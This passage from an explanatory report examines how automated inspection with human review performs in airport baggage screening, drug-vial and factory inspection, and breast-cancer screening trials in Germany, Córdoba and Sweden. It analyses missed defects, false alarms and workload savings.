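
Inspectors' accuracy on the full set of images may not carry over to the images that the software cleared or to those it rejected, because people can respond differently when targets become rarer or more common. About 26% of all the images contained a prohibited item, compared with 1.6% of those cleared and 63% of those rejected.

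### Projecting threats into real bags

Airports have a more direct way to measure misses. In threat image projection, the X-ray system occasionally adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Many countries require this. Under European Union rules, screeners whose scores are too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

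Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected an average of 88% of projected threats. The researchers then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the projected images. They had deliberately included extra misses, and after adjusting for this, they found that 34% of the images looked wrong in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

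Unrealistic images may be easier to spot, which would inflate the measured hit rate. But even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the realistic ones would still be about 82%.

The hit rate measures misses, not workload. A checkpoint with a deferral system could use the same method to test the software and the reviewer together. It would need to add the threats before the software processes the image, then count how many go undetected. Adding them only to the deferred images would measure the reviewer's misses but not the software's. The checkpoint would also have to check that the software recognises the weapon itself and not the faults left by the projection.

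### The grey channel in drug inspection

Manufacturers of injectable drugs have to inspect every container for particles, cracks and other defects. Their machines can have an "uncertain" output, which the industry guide *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025) calls a "grey eject channel". It collects containers with unclear results, including any that the machine may not have fully inspected because it stopped while they were inside.

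A camera can't reliably distinguish an air bubble from a particle, but bubbles disappear if the container rests for a while. The manufacturer can therefore set the machine to be strict, let the unclear containers stand and inspect them again. The second inspection has better evidence than the first, whereas a reviewer who looks at the same photograph has only the evidence the software had.

The guide says containers in the grey channel usually need no more than one re-inspection, and it advises against re-inspecting ordinary rejects. Repeated inspection gives a defective container more chances to pass. If an inspector catches a certain kind of particle 70% of the time, re-inspecting rejected containers with that particle would release 30% of them. Re-inspecting the remaining rejects would bring the total to 51%. The 70% figure is realistic because the guide treats particles as reliably detectable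 if the chance of finding them is at least that high.

The guide recommends that an inspector look at each container for about five seconds against a white background and five against a black one. It suggests a break of at least five minutes after every 30 minutes of work, and no more than four hours of inspection in total. If the four hours include the breaks, one person can inspect about 1,200 containers a day. For a batch of 100,000, a grey channel that collects 1% would take most of one inspector's day, and one that collects 5% would need about four inspectors for a day.

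These figures are calculated from the guide's rules because the guide doesn't report how many containers real grey channels collect or how many of those are defective. The rules also help in interpreting the mine's results. Inspectors there watched ten video feeds in 12-hour shifts, so the software was compared with people whose working conditions made misses likely.

### When people check only the rejects

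*Hard Lessons In Parenteral Automatic Visual Inspection* (Pathak, 2025) describes an AstraZeneca production line where people inspected the vials that a machine had rejected. In effect, the line treated each rejection as an unclear result.

The line filled large vials with only 1.5 millilitres of an antibody drug. When the machine spun a vial, the liquid climbed the glass and out of view of the particle sensor. The company switched to cameras, but these also reacted to scratches and other flaws in the glass, so false rejects rose. Engineers traced many of the scratches to cartons sliding around during shipping and put foam blocks on the pallets to hold the cartons still. False rejects fell by about half, and the foam seems to have been the main fix.

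Halving the false rejects would remove much of the reviewers' needless work without changing the software's cutoffs. But Pathak doesn't give the original false-reject rate, so the hours saved can't be calculated. The true defect rate was about 1%. The two-step inspection also gives no information about missed defects, because people saw only the vials that the machine had rejected.

### Checking what the machine passed

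To find misses, people have to inspect what the machine accepted. Ge, Wang and colleagues did this with bottles of glucose solution in *Intelligent Foreign Particle Inspection Machine for Injection Liquid Examination* (2009). Their machine is old and has no "uncertain" output, but the test is unusual because it checked for misses in both directions.

Over four days, the machine inspected 206,572 bottles and passed 168,455. Experienced workers reinspected the passed bottles and found 225 (0.13%) that should have failed. In the reverse test, of 60,268 bottles, workers inspected first and the machine then checked the bottles they had passed. It found 290 misses (0.48%), which workers confirmed. Ge and colleagues conclude that the machine's miss rate was a quarter of the workers'.

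The comparison favours the machine because each test counts only the misses that the second inspector notices, and the workers who checked for the machine's misses were the less reliable inspectors in this study. If they found 70% of those misses, the machine's true miss rate would be 0.19%. That is still well below the workers' 0.48%, so the machine probably did miss fewer defects, but by a smaller margin than in the published figures.

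It also rejected 18% of all bottles, and a machine that rejects more usually misses fewer defects. Workers re-inspected these rejects too, but Ge and colleagues don't report how many were sound. If 2% of all bottles were defective, about nine in ten rejects would have been sound.

The rejects came to about 9,500 bottles a day. At the ten seconds per container that Posset and colleagues recommend, inspecting them all would take 26 hours of work, which would require about eight inspectors with the recommended breaks. The study gives some evidence about both misses and workload, but a factory would need to know how many rejected bottles were sound to judge how much of that work was useful.

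The guide by Posset and colleagues includes a smaller version of this check, in which reviewers re-inspect about 5,000 containers after the machine. If they find no defects among 5,000 that it passed, the defect rate is probably below 0.06%, or below 0.09% if reviewers catch only 70% of defects.

*Fast Blob and Air Line Defects Detection*, a study of glass-tube production, describes a more complete test. Experts examined every tube, whether the machine had accepted or discarded it, so the test could count both misses and false rejects. In this stress test, however, the machine discarded a tube for a single defect, while normal production also considers the number and size of the defects. Error rates in daily use may therefore differ.

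### Tools that still lack measurements

Many newer systems have been used at real sites before anyone has measured their effect on missed defects or workload. In *Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal*, Turkar, Dighe and Dantu (2025) sent a four-legged robot through a 66-metre drainage tunnel. A vision-language model picked out areas that looked damaged, and the robot took close-up photographs of them. Two experts from the canal's operator agreed with the model's reasons for 61% of the areas it picked.

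In 94% of their ratings, the experts also judged that the model had missed nothing important. But they were working from photographs, and eight non-experts who rated the same scenes agreed in only 60% of their ratings. Counting actual misses would require somebody to inspect the tunnel walls. The claimed time saving is also an estimate. Turkar and colleagues extrapolated from a seven-minute run with three stops that a full inspection would take less than 90 minutes, including setup, compared with about two hours for a person. They don't mention any time for experts to review the photographs.

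In 2026, inspectors at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States began testing new software for inspecting manufactured parts. They had previously looked at each image in one program and typed their decisions into a spreadsheet. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026), Szklarzewski, George and colleagues describe how the software highlights suspicious areas and proposes outlines around possible defects. The inspector can accept, reject or adjust each outline, and still decides whether the part passes.

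In tests on stored images, the team compared 19 anomaly detectors on shiny metal parts photographed with three colour profiles. One detector's F1 score, averaged over good and defective parts, was 0.86 on the first profile but 0.17 on the second. A cutoff that works for one group of images could therefore be useless for another, even in the same factory, which is why the inspector's role matters.

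The researchers have not yet measured whether the tool makes inspections faster or more consistent. It saves each inspector's decision along with the defect's location, which the spreadsheet didn't. If the laboratory also records the time per part and has a second inspector recheck a sample of accepted parts, it could measure both workload and missed defects.

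## Breast-cancer screening: the largest field trials of three-way output

Breast-cancer screening is much like industrial inspection. In Germany it finds cancer in about six of every 1,000 women screened, so cancer is rarer than the defective parts in the factory example. Radiologists look at hundreds of images a week, and most are normal. A missed tumour can grow for two more years. A false alarm means recalling a healthy woman for more tests, sometimes including a biopsy. Unlike most manufacturers, doctors can follow up afterwards and learn which women developed cancer after a normal result.

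European programmes usually have two radiologists read every examination. In Germany, if either finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman. Many countries are short of radiologists, so they want to know whether software can take over some of the reading without more cancers being missed.

### Germany: "normal", no prediction or an alert

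The PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used the software. The rest formed the control group.

The software uses two models, each with its own cutoff. One model, tuned to miss very few cancers, tags about 60% of examinations "normal". The other, tuned to raise few false alarms, flags the most suspicious 1.5%. The remaining examinations, nearly 40%, get no confident prediction. Radiologists still read every examination, even though the two cutoffs resemble a double threshold. The alert for a highly suspicious examination, called the "safety net", appears only after a radiologist has judged the examination normal.

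Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds on 1,077. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers, but that is true only where the second radiologist had also judged the images normal. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 dismissed alerts pointed to real cancers.

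After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate may partly reflect unnecessary diagnoses.

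### When radiologists choose the cases

Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the "normal" examinations with the new software and then switched back to their old program for the rest, because for part of the study the new program couldn't zoom in on all four images at once, and colleagues using other programs couldn't always see its annotations. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group were tagged "normal", compared with 53.3% in the control group.

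Because of this bias, the researchers had to change their analysis plan. Without adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the other group. For the new analysis, the researchers estimated how likely each pair of radiologists was to use the software on an examination with a given tag. They gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group, and little to those from radiologists who almost always or almost never used the software.

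A simpler check is to adjust the published counts so that both groups have the same share of "normal" examinations. The AI group would then have 6.9 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 5.6, close to the published result, but recalls would be 46.6 and 36.4 per 1,000. The finding that recalls didn't rise therefore depends on the adjustment for which radiologists read the images. The difference in recalls may arise because radiologists who recall more women used the software more often, but the evidence on false alarms is still weaker than the evidence on detection.

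Eisemann and colleagues also tested their method on a placebo, where the true effect should be zero. It found a 0.8% difference in detection, with a plausible range from −9.9% to 11.6%. This is reassuring, but bias could still explain a good part of the 17.6% gain.

### The 56.7% saving

The 56.7% reduction in workload comes from a later calculation that assumes nobody reads the "normal" examinations, not from a measurement in PRAIM. In that scenario, detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15% lower.

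Even then, reading time would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of readings, because radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on "normal" examinations and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, skipping 56.7% of examinations would save about 43% of reading time.

The calculation also has to include cancers in the examinations that would go unread. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891 "normal" examinations. In the control group they found 25 in 107,164, nearly twice the rate. The numbers are so small that chance could explain the gap, and some radiologists may have switched programs after noticing something suspicious. But people may also look less carefully at images tagged "normal". At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36 cancers in its "normal" examinations instead of 20. Neither figure includes cancers that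 the radiologists also missed.

### Córdoba: two strategies for every woman

In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested leaving low-risk images unread. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the software scored each of 31,301 examinations from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

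Every examination also went through ordinary double reading without the software, so no woman depended on the software alone and the trial itself saved no work. The workload figure compares the number of readings each strategy needed.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
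| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Healthy women recalled | about 1,300 | about 1,500 |

The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 15.2% more cancers. But recalls rose by 14.8%, above the researchers' limit of 5%. The 30 additional cancers came with about 190 additional false alarms.

Because both strategies covered the same women, the trial can show which cancers each one missed:

| | AI strategy found it | AI strategy missed it |
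|---|---|---|
| Standard reading found it | 174 | 24 |
| Standard reading missed it | 54 | unknown |

Of the 24 cancers that only standard reading found, 11 were in images that no radiologist read under the AI strategy. The other 13 were in images that two radiologists read with the software's help and cleared. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares only the 11 with the 54 cancers that standard reading missed. The AI strategy missed all 24, so the fair comparison is 24 with 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

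The paired design also shows how much work it takes to find the cancers in low-scoring images. Standard reading of those 19,917 examinations took 39,834 readings and found 11 cancers, or about 3,600 readings per cancer. At the German average of 39 seconds for a "normal" examination, that is about 39 hours of a radiologist's time per cancer. For the images that the AI strategy sent to radiologists, it took 100 readings to find each cancer. ScreenPoint Medical adds that 10 of the 11 cancers (91%) were each noticed by only one of the two standard readers, so a single reader would probably have found about six.

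Leaving images unread can only reduce the number of cancers found, so the increase in detection must have come from the software's help with the remaining images. A screening programme could keep that help and still have someone read the low-scoring images.

The saving also depends on the cutoff. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, an earlier test on stored mammograms, found that leaving examinations with scores of 5 or below unread would cut the workload by 47% but exclude 7% of the examinations in which radiologists had correctly identified cancer. A cutoff of 2 would cut the workload by 17% and exclude 1% of those examinations.

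One cutoff may not suit every kind of image either. Nine of the 11 unread cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which produce a three-dimensional image of the breast. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives separate workload savings for tomosynthesis and ordinary mammography. These savings imply that about one in 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations contained a cancer that standard reading found, compared with about one in 5,400 unread mammograms. These rates are based on very few cancers, but they are a reason to check each type of scanner separately.

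The main weakness of the paired design is the unknown cell in the table, the cancers that both strategies missed. The capture-recapture formula from the mine gives 24 × 54 / 174, or about 7, and again the true number is probably higher. Following the women for longer would reveal some of these cancers, but it couldn't show which strategy leaves fewer behind, because doctors treated every cancer that either one found.

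### Sweden: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning each woman to one strategy. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in a control group with standard double reading. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read.

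The trial used the same software version as Córdoba, but no image was meant to go unread. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more. Radiologists were told to turn these marks on only after reading the images themselves.

The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). The number of false alarms was similar, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

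Radiologists kept false alarms down partly by overruling the software. They were supposed to recall women whose examinations scored in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. As a planned fallback, radiologists gave the standard double reading to the 342 examinations that the software failed to analyse.

### Interval cancers as a measure of misses

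An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. Because a symptom, rather than the screening images, often leads to the diagnosis, interval cancers can reveal cases that both the radiologist and the software missed. Comparisons between software and people leave out these shared misses, so interval cancers are the best available measure of misses in screening.

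*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI's final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93, a 12% reduction.

The plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial narrowly met its goal. It doesn't establish that the software reduces interval cancers. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes the researchers as saying the trial was not large enough to show this.

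Sensitivity, the share of known cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers) that screening found, was 80.5% in the trial's AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Most of this gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

The AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group 355, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer. Chance may explain some of the difference. Many of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing and would have been found by standard reading in a later round, and a few might never have caused harm. Early detection can still benefit these women, but it is different from preventing a cancer that would have appeared within two years.

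Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of how many cancers radiologists miss. Some grow so fast that the earlier images show no sign of them. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classed 17% of 46 interval cancers as clear misses and 41% as truly invisible, with the rest in between. A slow-growing cancer that radiologists miss may also go undetected until the next screening round, in which case it is never counted as an interval cancer.

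A randomised trial can still compare misses, because fast-growing cancers should be equally common in both groups. But these cancers make a difference in misses harder to detect. If the Swiss share applied to MASAI, about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers would have been visible on the images. The 18% increase that the trial couldn't rule out would be about 17 more interval cancers. If all 17 were visible, visible misses would have risen by more than half. The best estimate is still a decrease in interval cancers, but 106,000 women were too few to show whether misses rose or fell.

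MASAI also covered only one round of screening at four Swedish sites, with one brand of scanner and one AI system. England is now running a larger trial. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun.

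### The three trials compared

Each pair of figures gives the result with the software first and without it second.

| | Germany (PRAIM) | Córdoba | Sweden (MASAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the groups were formed | Radiologists chose | Both strategies for every woman | At random |
| Readers for low-risk images | Two | None | One |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 and 5.7 | 7.3 and 6.3 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
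| Healthy women recalled per 1,000 | 31 and 33 | 48 and 42 | 14.6 and 14.5 |
| Change in readings | None measured | 63.6% fewer | 44.2% fewer |
| Evidence on misses | Follow-up still to come | 24 and 54 cancers that only the other strategy found | 82 and 93 interval cancers |

Radiologists found more cancers with the software in all three trials, despite the different designs. False alarms rose in Córdoba, stayed level in Sweden, and stayed level in Germany only after adjustment for who read the images. The programmes differ in how readily they recall women, so the rows are more useful for comparing the two figures within a trial than for ranking the trials.

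Sweden's result is the strongest because it combines random assignment, a real reduction in readings and a count of interval cancers. But it applies to a system in which a radiologist sees every image. Córdoba's larger reduction in workload depends on removing that last reader, and the study's design can't show how this affects interval cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence does not support replacing radiologists with autonomous software.

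ScreenPoint Medical itself notes that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. Elías-Cabot and colleagues say in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* that a programme would need automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the software before it could leave images unread.

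### What a factory could copy

The labour saving in the Swedish MASAI trial would not carry over to a factory where one inspector looks at each part. Readings fell because most examinations went from two readers to one. The AI group averaged 1.15 readings per examination and the control group 2.07. With the same scheme, such a factory would go from 1 to about 1.15 readings per part, or about 15% more work. To save labour, it would have to leave some parts unseen by an inspector, as in the Córdoba strategy.

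The German safety net would be easier to adapt to factory inspection. The inspector decides first, so the software can't influence that initial decision. In the AI group, alerts appeared on fewer than 1% of examinations. The alerts add a little work, so the safety net suits a factory whose main goal is to miss fewer defects.

Breast screening has follow-up tests that can correct a false alarm, whereas a factory that scraps every rejected part does not. Doctors can use ultrasound or a biopsy to find out whether a recalled woman has cancer, so screening can tolerate a first test whose alarms are usually false. In Córdoba, only 13% of recalled women had cancer.

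The cutoffs wouldn't transfer to a factory. The German system was trained on more than two million images to find one disease, whereas a factory may have a few dozen examples of each defect and change its products every year. Even hospitals can't simply copy each other's settings. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's software at 12 British sites, where live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the cutoff needed recalibrating.

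Factories can copy the trial designs more easily than the software. A factory can assign parts to two policies at random, or run both policies on the same parts, without asking anyone's consent. The Córdoba table has an unknown cell, the cancers that both policies missed, because doctors can't do biopsies on thousands of women with normal mammograms. A factory can estimate the equivalent number by cutting open a random sample of the parts that both policies passed.

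The nearest industrial equivalent of an interval cancer is a defect a customer reports after delivery. To use these reports, a factory would have to record which policy it applied to each serial number and wait long enough for faults to appear.
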